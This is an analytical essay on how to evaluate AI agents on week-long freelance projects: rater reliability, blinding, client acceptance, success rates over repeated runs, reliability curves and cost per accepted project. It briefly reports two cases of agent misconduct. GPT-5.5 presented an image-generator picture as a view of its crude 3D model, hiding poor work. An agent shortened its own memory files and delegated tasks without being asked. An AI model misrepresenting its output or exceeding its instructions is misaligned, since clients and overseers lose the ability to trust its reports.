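The stock system for the two shops would not have been eligible for the index. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that raters cannot easily judge in a web browser, such as code that runs on a server. They also excluded mobile apps, teamwork, projects that require contact with the client, and work whose value emerges only later, such as improving a website's search ranking. Many of these exclusions probably make the index easier for agents. But the researchers also removed most commercial writing because AI could already do much of it, which makes the index harder. An automation rate of 41.3% therefore does not estimate the share of all freelance work that agents can do.

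The raters stand in for clients, but they did not write the brief, don't have to use the result, and lose nothing if they are wrong. They had up to 20 minutes for each project and took 11.4 minutes on average. That is enough time to notice that a video is only eight seconds long, but a week-long project can contain faults that take much longer to find.

Mazeika and colleagues report that raters agreed 94.4% of the time. But nearly all the work was bad, and two raters who each approved 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, since both would almost always reject. The figure doesn't imply that the raters were guessing, but it is little evidence of how well they would agree about work that is nearly good enough. The researchers expected agreement to fall as the agents improved, and suggested using more experienced raters and longer reviews. For agents that pass two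 fifths of the projects, evaluators should measure agreement again and report it separately for approved and rejected work.

AI judges are not yet an adequate substitute for human raters. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted it until its scores for four older models matched the human raters' overall. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer choose between two versions of an agent, but it could not establish that a client would accept the work.

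### Blind comparison and what to tell the client

The raters for the index know which version the professional made, because they use it as their reference. This could bias them in either direction. They might look harder for faults in the agent's work, particularly as their training describes common AI mistakes, or they might judge it more leniently because they are impressed that a machine managed the project at all.

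In a blind comparison, the raters would see two unlabelled versions in random order. Raters might still recognise AI work by its style, so they should also guess which version is which. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the comparison was not blind.

The evaluator should also pay a second professional to do some of the projects. In the index, the original professional's version sets the standard, so people score 100% by definition. But raters would sometimes judge another competent freelancer's work to be worse than the original. If that freelancer's work passed 70% of the time, an agent that passed 41% of the time would be succeeding at about 59% of the human rate. METR uses human-written code as a baseline for the same purpose, but the index has no equivalent.

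Blinding is harder when the judge is a real client. An evaluator could pass off the agent's work as a freelancer's, but this would deceive someone who is paying for the work and may be sharing confidential records. Telling the client in advance that an agent will do the work avoids the deception but may change the verdict. Some clients would inspect the work more closely, and others would refuse it on principle.

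A fair compromise is for the evaluator to tell every client that either a person or an agent will do the work, obtain their consent, assign the projects at random, and reveal who did each one after the client has decided whether to accept it. Any questions to the client should go through the same written channel, whether a person or an agent is asking. Clients can then judge the work without knowing who did it and without being lied to, much as patients in a drug trial agree to take part without knowing whether they will get the drug or a placebo.

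To test whether agents can replace workers, the evaluator should tell the client that an agent built the system and ask again whether they accept it. The client may reasonably wonder who will repair it later, since a freelancer can be reached and has a reputation to protect. If many clients change their minds, agents can't yet replace freelancers, even if they can do the work.

### Clients who accept poor work or reject good work

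Clients often hire a professional because they lack the skill to do the work, so they may also lack the skill to judge it. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work, a client called Anna plans to sell a home she moved out of in August 2024 and asks whether October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. An agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it did not mention that Anna would lose the break if she sold after about the end of August 2027.

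Anna would probably have accepted this answer because it was clear, correct and relevant to the question. The omission would matter only if the sale ran late, and by then it would be too late to ask for a correction.

Agents can also hide poor work, whether or not they intend to. For the bathroom project in the index, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room that was supposed to be a view of its 3D model. It had actually made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would not have noticed the problem until a builder tried to use the 3D model.

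An evaluator can reduce this problem by having an independent expert inspect the work and list any serious faults in plain language before the client accepts or refuses it. For the stock system, the expert might write, "If both shops sell the same part at the same moment, the count will be wrong." The owner knows how often that happens and whether it matters. Because the agent has already delivered the work, the inspection doesn't count as help, but the expert's fee is part of the cost of using the agent.

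Clients also refuse sound work. The client may have changed suppliers during the week, or may want a feature that isn't in the brief. To keep such cases from counting against the agent, the client should give a written reason for each refusal and connect it to the brief. A replacement judge, named before the run, can then decide the cases where the reason is unrelated to the brief. The judge should also review a sample of the acceptances, because if evaluators investigate only refusals, every correction will raise the agent's score.

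### Taste and price

A sceptic could object that acceptance is the wrong measure because it depends on taste and price as well as quality. One client may like a cheerful logo that another finds childish, and a shop owner might accept a clumsy stock system for $50 but refuse it for $3,200.

The evaluator has to fix the price in advance, and the client has to have something to lose. If the evaluator pays for the work, a client may accept almost anything because it is free. If clients can refuse to pay and still keep the files, they have a reason to refuse good work. The evaluator could instead give the client $3,200 at the start, to keep or exchange for the finished system. A client who chooses the system has shown that it is worth at least that much to them.

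Taste is harder to deal with, but it explains less of the disagreement than the objection suggests. The Decoder reports that many of the rejections in METR's study of maintainers were due to basic functional errors rather than style. Reviewers with different tastes would still agree that an unfixed bug is a failure.

Taste matters more when both versions are imperfect. Raters for the index compared two agents' versions of a project and could prefer either one or call them equal. They agreed 57% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They preferred opposite versions only 6% of the time, so most of their disagreements were about whether either version was better.

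In some work, satisfying the client's taste is also much of the job. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a designer at Epoch AI made a simple one. Rejecting the cluttered chart was a matter of taste, but a designer who couldn't learn a client's taste from examples would soon lose the client.

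The objection that acceptance depends on a client's taste is strongest against a demonstration with a single client, who may happen to be easy or hard to please. If there are many clients and projects are randomly assigned to agents or freelancers, differences in taste should affect both groups about equally. Researchers should then report the agents' acceptance rate alongside the freelancers' rate.

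### Whether the work lasts

METR, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety all judged work at or near delivery, but some faults in a stock system would appear only later. The low-stock warning might fail when the clocks change, or the accountant's export might break at the end of the tax year. A small error in handling returned parts might go unnoticed in the first week and make hundreds of stock counts wrong by the summer.

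Use over several months would reveal these faults, but continued use does not prove that the system is good. The owner may keep a bad system because moving 4,000 lines of stock to another one would be a nuisance. An employee may quietly correct the counts every Friday, making the agent's work look better than it is. The owner may also abandon a good system because one of the shops closes.

Three months after delivery, staff could check the system more directly by counting the shelf stock of 200 randomly chosen parts and comparing the counts with its records. The owner would also record every repair to the system and the hours it took. The evaluator would collect the same data on systems built by freelancers, since those also contain faults and need repairs.

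Waiting three months is awkward because new models appear every few weeks, and the agent under test may be obsolete before the results arrive. An evaluator can publish the client's verdict at once and add the later results afterward. The delay matters less for the claim that an agent can do such work at all. A firm deciding whether to stop hiring developers has more reason to wait, because it will depend on the system long after the model that built it is obsolete.

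## Repeated attempts and the success rate they support

Three months after accepting the stock system, the owner of the bicycle-parts shops finds that its counts are still right. The agent has now finished one project once. A neighbour with two hardware shops wants a similar system and asks how likely the agent is to succeed again. Rerunning the agent on the bicycle project would give only limited evidence about its chances on the hardware project.

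### What pass@k and pass^k measure

Besides pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a project succeeds, evaluators use pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If p is the agent's chance of success on a project and its attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

and the evaluator averages each number over all the projects in the test. With a p of 0.7 and four attempts, pass@4 is 99% and pass^4 is 24%.

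pass@k suits the possibility claim, since one good run is enough to establish it. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a best-case success also report pass@k for a large k, or the success rate per dollar spent. pass^k suits the reliability claim, because a single failure counts against the agent. It comes from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recalls that GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded there in 61% of single attempts but managed eight successes out of eight only 25% of the time.

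A client who orders one system cares mainly about the single-attempt success rate. The pass^k metric can show whether that rate reflects chance variation between runs or differences between projects.

Evaluators estimate both numbers from a limited set of runs. If c of n runs on a project succeed, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the estimates as

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

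With four successes in six runs, pass@2 is 93% and pass^2 is 40%. The formulas assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. An evaluator who reruns the stock project therefore has to restore the original spreadsheet before each run, because an agent that starts with the duplicates already merged has less to do.

### Luck between runs and differences between projects

A 50% success rate can describe very different agents. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall rate is 50% and

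$$\text{pass@}4 = \tfrac13+\tfrac13(1-0.5^4) \approx 0.65 \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^4 = \tfrac13+\tfrac13(0.5^4) \approx 0.35$$

If the agent instead had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task, the overall rate would still be 50%, but pass@4 would be 94% and pass^4 would be 6%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that, for the same average success rate, pass^k is higher and pass@k is lower when tasks differ in difficulty than when they are all equally difficult.

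The difference matters to a client deciding whether to retry a failed project. A third attempt by the coin-toss agent is as likely to succeed as the first. After two failures by the GPT-5 mixture, there is an 80% chance that the agent will never complete the project. The mixture's pass@k cannot rise above two thirds, however many retries it gets.

It also affects how an evaluator should allocate a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent with the GPT-5 mixture attempts ten projects six times each. Those 60 runs measure its overall success rate about as precisely as single runs on 14 different projects. Repeating the same ten projects endlessly would only match the precision of single runs on 15. Repeats show how much luck affects the result on a given project, but an evaluator needs new projects to learn how the agent will do for the neighbour.

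Recent measurements are closer to the GPT-5 mixture than to coin tosses. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, all successes or all failures, when independent runs would have produced about 60%. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing tasks, each model had eight runs:

| Model | Single attempt | All eight succeed | All eight, if coin tosses |
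|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | under 0.1% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same single-attempt success rate, but of the two, only GLM-5.2 has tasks that it completes on every attempt. Someone who knew which tasks those were could assign them to GLM-5.2 with some confidence. Opus 5.5 also gains from retries, with a pass@8 of 87%, but it failed every attempt on about one task in eight.

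Publishing only an agent's best run hides much of the variation between its runs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven models three runs at each of 36 research tasks, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours and scores from 0 to 1. The strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart on average scores but only 0.122 apart on best of three. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), counting the best of three runs raised one agent's pass rates by 15 to 19 percentage points. Yet many papers report only a single-attempt rate, often from a single run, a practice that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran 500 tasks ten times each, criticizes.

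Requiring repeated success also shortens time horizons considerably. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who used METR's data to find the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. It was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. By that ratio, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would have a four-run horizon of about 17 hours.

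### How many projects a success rate needs

Suppose an agent completes ten independent projects out of ten. An agent with a true success rate of 74% would do this about 5% of the time, since 0.74 to the power 10 is roughly 0.05. With 95% confidence, then, ten out of ten supports only the claim that the rate is above 74%. In general, n successes without a failure support a rate above

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

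For a single success, this is 5%. The same reasoning gives the number of projects an evaluator needs for other rates:

| Success rate to support | Projects needed if none fails | Projects needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The evaluator has to set the number of projects beforehand. Otherwise a company could stop testing as soon as its agent had a good streak, which would be another way of leaving failures unreported.

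A small research group could test an agent on five week-long projects, and five straight successes would support the claim that it succeeds more often than not. Establishing 95% reliability would require 59 straight successes, on projects that would take a person 2,360 hours in total, so a small demonstration cannot establish it, however impressive each project is.

These numbers also hold only if the projects are a random sample of the kind named in the claim. Results from fifty-nine stock systems for bicycle shops are weak evidence about booking systems for dentists. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty, and no confidence interval corrects for a badly chosen sample.

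### The half-life model

Because long tests are so expensive, it would be useful to calculate an agent's reliability on week-long projects from its results on shorter ones. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to do this. Ord assumed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, with the work measured in human time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

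$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds at half of 40-hour projects and a quarter of 80-hour ones. The reasoning is that a longer task has more steps where the attempt can fail.

The model makes definite predictions about high success rates. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, so this agent would have one of about 13 hours. To succeed at 90% of 40-hour projects, it would need a 50% horizon of

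$$\frac{40}{\log_2(1/0.9)} \approx 263 \text{ hours}$$

or more than six working weeks.

Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve. It can be written as

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When κ is 1, this is the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that κ was below 1 for every model and typically about 0.6. With κ below 1, agents would do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

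For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the choice of curve makes a great difference to the task lengths at which it reaches higher success rates:

| Success rate | Half-life model | METR's curve (slope 0.6) | Weibull curve (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 3 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |

On the Weibull curve, agents would need a 50% horizon of about 924 hours, instead of 263, to succeed on 90% of 40-hour tasks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents that start with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach that success rate in about 16 months instead of ten.

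Zhao argues that curves of this kind can't show whether the hazard really falls during a task. If half of all projects were hard for an agent, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half were easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, the agent would complete 72% of 10-hour projects, 56% of 20-hour ones and 47% of 30-hour ones. With a single constant hazard and the same 72% success rate on 10-hour projects, it would complete only 51% and 37% of the longer ones. The agent's hazard would therefore seem to fall as it works, even though it is constant on every project, because the long projects it completes are mostly easy ones.

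Repeated runs can partly separate the two explanations, because all runs of a project share its difficulty. Zhao used METR's repeated runs this way and found no sign of a falling hazard, and for several leading models the hazard seemed to rise. This result assumes, doubtfully, that the early part of a long task is as easy as a short task. Zhao tested this assumption by giving a small model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step chain. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers the model had to consult.

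Other evidence is also divided. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that the hazard accelerates over long runs and advises companies to plan for less than a constant hazard would allow. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) finds that exponential decay and METR's curve rank the models nearly the same way on these mathematical puzzles, so the results give little reason to prefer either.

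The half-life model remains a convenient rough guide near the 50% horizon. But neither it nor the alternative models are good enough to predict the success rate on week-long projects from results on one-day tasks, so an evaluator who wants that rate has to run week-long projects.

### Why METR does not publish 99% horizons

Ord thinks much useful work requires 99% reliability, but finds that a Weibull curve fitted to METR's data gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's own curve does. The two curves fit the data about equally well.

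METR does not publish 99% horizons. It says they would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short and would therefore be hard to design and to time people on. The results would also be more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar.

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's method, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, which agrees with the 299 in the table above. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be allowed to have faulty scoring. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent could not score above 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

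Even the 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit high and low success rates separately. If an agent improves on very long tasks, the curve flattens, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the agent hasn't become worse at anything. Jonas Moss examines a further problem in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), which is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. An agent's success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length therefore differs from its success rate on a task drawn at random, and the choice between them changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The rate for a random task is the relevant one for the neighbour, who can't know whether the hardware-shop project is typical.

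### Scoring reliability separately from success

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, they defined twelve metrics under four headings: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. They ran 15 models five times on each task of τ-bench and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, and on GAIA hardly at all.

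One of the metrics, outcome consistency, applies directly to repeated projects. For each task it is

$$C = (2\hat p-1)^2$$

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all the runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. An earlier version of the formula wrongly gave zero to every task without unanimous runs, so figures from the preprint are out of date.

An agent that always fails also scores 1 for outcome consistency. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the lowest-ranked agent completes only 17% of tasks but scores 0.80, while the most accurate agent completes 80% and scores 0.85. The metric should therefore be reported alongside a success rate. This also limits what the headline finding means for clients, who may prefer an agent that succeeds more often even if its consistency score has not changed. The tasks were also much shorter than a week, and the newest models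 in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest.

Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task five ways and found that many models were sensitive to the wording, although they coped well with technical faults. Six runs of a week-long test from an identical brief would miss this variation, so an evaluator could have different people rewrite the owner's two-page brief without changing the requirements.

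The other idea is to ask the agent, after it delivers, how confident it is. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 projects and flags 15 of its 20 failures as doubtful. A client who uses only the unflagged projects gets 80 good ones and five bad ones, a success rate of 94%. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models state more accurate confidence levels on average, but have not consistently become better at telling their successes from their failures.

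### People as the pass mark

Professionals also sometimes miss deadlines, misread briefs, deliver work that clients reject, or stop replying to clients. If 20 freelancers took on the stock system and 14 delivered an acceptable version on time, an agent that succeeded 70% of the time would match them. Requiring a 95% success rate would hold the agent to a standard that the people it might replace do not meet.

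METR's human data can't supply this pass mark. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of METR's tasks lack a usable human time, in some cases because too few people succeeded. But METR says its contractors often failed for irrelevant reasons, so it left failed attempts out when estimating task lengths. People paid to try an unfamiliar task are under less pressure to finish than freelancers with a client waiting.

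Taking these human failures at face value leads to strange results. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares Claude's success rates with those of METR's contractors and arrives at the figure in its title, which is more than 800,000 years. The post concludes that such comparisons need better human baselines, and it does not present the figure as a realistic estimate.

Ord's comparison of curves has the same weakness, but it suggests that an agent that matches people on week-long projects may fall behind them on month-long ones. The fitted κ was about 0.37 for people and 0.6 for agents. If a person and an agent both had a 40-hour horizon, the person would complete 31% of 160-hour projects and the agent 20%. On 10-hour projects the agent would do better, completing 74% to the person's 66%.

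The pass mark should be based on how often people succeed when they have the same briefs, question allowance, deadlines and judges as the agent. Late, rejected and abandoned projects all count as failures. An evaluator who times people to establish how long a project takes can record their failures from the same attempts.

Showing that an agent is about as reliable as people takes a large sample, because both success rates are uncertain. If agents and freelancers both succeed 80% of the time, an evaluator would need about 200 projects from each to have an 80% chance of ruling out that the agent is more than 10 percentage points worse. Allowing a gap of 20 points reduces this to about 50 each. Giving both the same projects would reduce the number needed, since some of the differences in difficulty would cancel out.

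### Whether 50%, 80% or a higher rate should count

METR uses a 50% success rate mainly because it can estimate that rate most precisely. Critics object to how people interpret it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus lists the 50% rate as one of "two important asterisks" on METR's time horizons, and Epoch AI makes a similar point. Neither objection is a reason to distrust the measurement. METR itself warns against delegating tasks to AI based on a 50% success rate, since some tasks need 98% or more.

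Others think critics ask for too much. In a forum discussion started by Adams, one participant argues that most tasks in AI research need little reliability, because many experiments fail anyway and a few successes provide most of the value. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required rate depends on how autonomously the agent works. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable without that review.

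Much of the disagreement arises because users differ in what they can do after a failure. A software company with good tests can discard a bad system and run the agent again, so it may profit from a 50% success rate. But if the agent resembles METR's GPT-5 example, four attempts will produce a working system for 65% of projects, not the 94% expected if the attempts were independent. The bicycle-parts owner can't discard a bad system without recognising that it is bad, so even an 80% success rate may be too low unless an expert inspects the work.

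The sensible minimum success rate depends on the claim, though no single rate suits every client. The possibility claim needs no minimum rate. The reliability claim, that an agent "usually" succeeds, requires more than 50%, though 80% would be a more useful target. For the replacement claim, the agent should match the success rate of people given the same briefs, or exceed it if the agent's failures are harder to notice or repair.

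The published result should include the number of projects, the runs on each, and every failure, so that clients can apply their own threshold. For example, if an agent completed 45 of 50 randomly chosen projects at the first attempt, the result would support a success rate of just over 80%. A client who needs 90% would have to wait for a larger test, even though the agent completed exactly 90% of the projects in this one.

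## Cost compared with a human worker

Of the three claims, only the replacement claim requires the agent to match a person's cost, because it concerns what a client can use instead of hiring someone. A freelancer charges $3,200 for a stock system, so an agent that completed 45 out of 50 would still be of no use to the bicycle-parts owner if each one cost $50,000. The possibility and reliability claims concern whether the agent can do the work, so a working system counts towards them even if it costs $50,000.

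### Whether an expensive success counts

People who want early warning of new abilities have good reason to count expensive successes, because work that only a rich company can afford this year may soon be cheap. A July note by METR (2026) on measuring capability quotes research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that a fixed level of ability becomes "dramatically cheaper over time". Some work also has no human price for comparison. When an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, no client could have hired a mathematician to deliver the same result in a week.

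The opposing argument is that a success with an unlimited budget may owe more to the budget than to the agent's ability. METR's note cites AlphaCode, an early program-writing system that solved almost none of its problems on the first attempt, but over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

This objection is strongest where an automatic test can pick out the one good attempt in a million, and open-ended projects have no such test. Brown and colleagues, also cited in METR's note, found that without an automatic test, common methods of choosing among attempts stop improving after several hundred attempts. Having a person choose instead would count as human help. An expensive success on an open-ended project is therefore less suspect than one on a programming puzzle, and it should count towards the possibility claim as long as the company publishes the cost.

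### Cost per accepted project

Besides the fee for using the model, the client pays for failed runs, for preparing the agent's environment and the brief, for checking the result, and for any damage from bad work that nobody catches. METR recommends counting every expense, including any experiments the agent runs.

Leaving damage aside for the moment, the cost per accepted project is

$$C = \frac{r+v}{s}+\frac{F}{N}$$

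Here r is the cost of a run, v the cost of checking it, s the success rate, F the set-up cost and N the number of projects that share that cost. The first term extends cost-of-pass, a measure Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025 that divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success.

Suppose a run costs $200, checking costs $100, the agent succeeds 40% of the time, and a set-up costing $1,000 serves 20 projects. The agent needs 2.5 runs on average for each accepted project, so runs and checks come to $750. Set-up adds $50, for a total of $800. The success rate makes a large difference:

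| Success rate | Runs per accepted project | Cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | $1,550 |
| 40% | 2.5 | $800 |
| 80% | 1.25 | $425 |

Projects in the Remote Labor Index cost a little over $600 on average when people did them, so the agent would be too expensive at 40% and good value at 80%. But Mazeika and colleagues also report a median price of $200, and the agent would cost more than that even at 80%.

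The average project in the index took 28.9 hours, so the pay works out at about $22 an hour. At that rate, a 40-hour project would cost $876, slightly more than the agent's $800. The stock system costs $3,200 because its developer charges $80 an hour. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for skilled AI engineers, a week's work costs $6,000. The agent could therefore cost 91%, 25% or 13% as much as a person, depending on whom the client would otherwise hire.

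A freelancer's work also needs checking and sometimes fails. If the client pays $876 whether or not the work is good, spends $100 on checking, and gets acceptable work 90% of the time, each accepted project costs $1,084. An evaluator should use the same formula for the agent and the freelancer, with prices for the projects that the agent completes. In the first test of the index, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

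### Failures that repeat and failures that nobody notices

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, even after earlier failures, but real agents often fail the same project repeatedly. An agent like METR's GPT-5 example succeeds on half of its first attempts but can never complete about a third of the projects. If a run and a check cost $300 together, its first attempts cost $600 per success, excluding set-up.

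A second attempt is much worse value than the first. The agent can never do most of the projects it fails once, so a second attempt has only a one-in-six chance of success and costs $1,800 per success. A third attempt costs $3,000 per success and a fourth $5,400. A client who could hire someone for $876 should do so after the first failure. The bicycle-parts owner, whose alternative costs $3,200, should stop after the third attempt.

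The formula also assumes that the client recognises every failure. Suppose the check misses one failure in ten, and each bad system the client accepts causes $5,000 of damage through wrong orders and lost sales. With a 40% success rate, 13% of accepted systems would be bad, and the cost per accepted system would rise from $800 to about $1,350. With an 80% success rate, it would rise only from $425 to about $540, because there would be fewer failures to miss.

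*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations of software teams that combine people and agents. Teams with medium or highly capable agents were cheaper than human-only teams in almost every scenario, while weak agents brought no consistent saving. Capability mattered more than the price of the model because better agents introduced fewer bugs and needed less supervision. On average, 61% of the spending on agents went to security audits, code review and writing tests, and 28% went to building features. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about bugs, but they suggest that checking software can cost more than building it.

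Measures of savings can leave out the cost of failed attempts. Mazeika and colleagues define "autoflation" as the fall in the cost of completing all the projects in the index when the cheapest successful worker, human or AI, does each one. If an agent fails a project, the measure uses the human price and excludes what the client spent on the agent.

Suppose ten projects cost $633 each when people do them, and an agent can complete four of them at $200 each, leaving people to do the other six. Autoflation would show a saving of 27%. But a client who doesn't know in advance which four will succeed has to run the agent on all ten. With the six failed runs and ten checks at $100 each included, the total is 7% more than hiring people for all ten projects. Autoflation is a reasonable measure of what agents could save if clients could predict which projects they would fail, which clients mostly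 can't do yet.

### What long runs have cost

Costs in the open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed range from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to the difficulty of the task. One reason is that an agent can run up costs while it waits. For their own iPhone app, building and submission cost only $25 of the $991 total, and waiting for Apple's decision cost nearly all the rest. Partway through the wait, the agent delegated its status checks to subagents and shortened its memory files without being asked, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The researchers think changes to the scaffold could have reduced the total by a factor of ten.

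The eight hours of set-up, at $80 an hour, and another $50 of model use cost $690. This would add about 70% to the cost of a single app, but only about $35 per app if spread across 20.

The cheapest results come from projects that a machine can check. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in a run that cost $251. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for a human doing the same work is two weeks, which would cost $6,400 at $80 an hour. The $251 excludes failed runs, but the agent could fail many times before a person became cheaper.

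OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents in everyday work, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over a five-day week, the median comes to at least $3,000, close to the freelancer's price for the stock system. But the figures use the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, not its own costs, and this spending comes on top of the researcher's salary. OpenAI doesn't report how many projects of a given size the money paid for, so nobody outside the company can calculate a cost per accepted project.

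Supervision can also be a large expense. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent spent about ten weeks designing and testing neural networks. It used tens of millions of tokens and roughly 2,400 hours on graphics processors, the chips that train such networks. A person also spent one or two hours a day watching for problems while the work was active. If they did this every weekday, supervision took 50 to 100 hours, more than a full working week. The researchers say they are not claiming that the agent was cheaper than a person.

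### The budget at which people become the better buy

METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon to compare the costs of agents and people. An evaluator plots how much progress an agent makes on a problem as it spends more money, then plots the same for people. Agents tend to make quick progress at first and then stall, while people keep improving. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross. Above it, a person achieves more than an agent for the same money.

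METR interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each 1% improvement in speed takes about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain, especially because the value of people's time is hard to judge. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

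METR then gave agents about $10,000 per run to improve on an existing record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up on retesting, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The Decoder reports that the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. A week of human work costs $6,000 at METR's rate, so a client with that budget would have done better to hire a person for this problem.

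Newer models might change that result, since METR tested nothing more recent than Opus 4.8. The problem is also unusually hard, because skilled people had already made 78 rounds of improvements, and it has an automatic score, which an open-ended project lacks. The shape of the curves is more likely than the dollar amounts to apply to other work. Even if an agent beats a person at $1,000, running it twice may not double the benefit. METR's explanation is that the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has found them, further spending achieves little.

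### Falling prices and faster delivery

Cheaper models would reduce the cost of runs, but not of checking or set-up. In the worked example, cutting the cost of a run by 90%, from $200 to $20, lowers the cost per accepted project from $800 to $350. A free model would still leave $300 for checking and set-up. If the stock system needs a $400 expert inspection instead of a $100 check, the cost per accepted project starts at $1,550. Cutting the run cost by 90% would then reduce it to $1,100, while doubling the success rate would reduce it to $800.

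Spending on experiments also limits the savings. It made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs, so cutting the model's price by 90% would have lowered the total by only 9 to 27%. METR thinks its scaffold ran experiments inefficiently, and a better one could save more.

Gundlach and colleagues found that frontier performance requires more and more spending, even as older abilities become cheap. The first agents to reliably complete open-ended week-long projects may therefore be expensive, and a cost comparison made when they appear could be out of date within months. Evaluators can publish the number of tokens used as well as the price paid, so that readers can recalculate the cost later.

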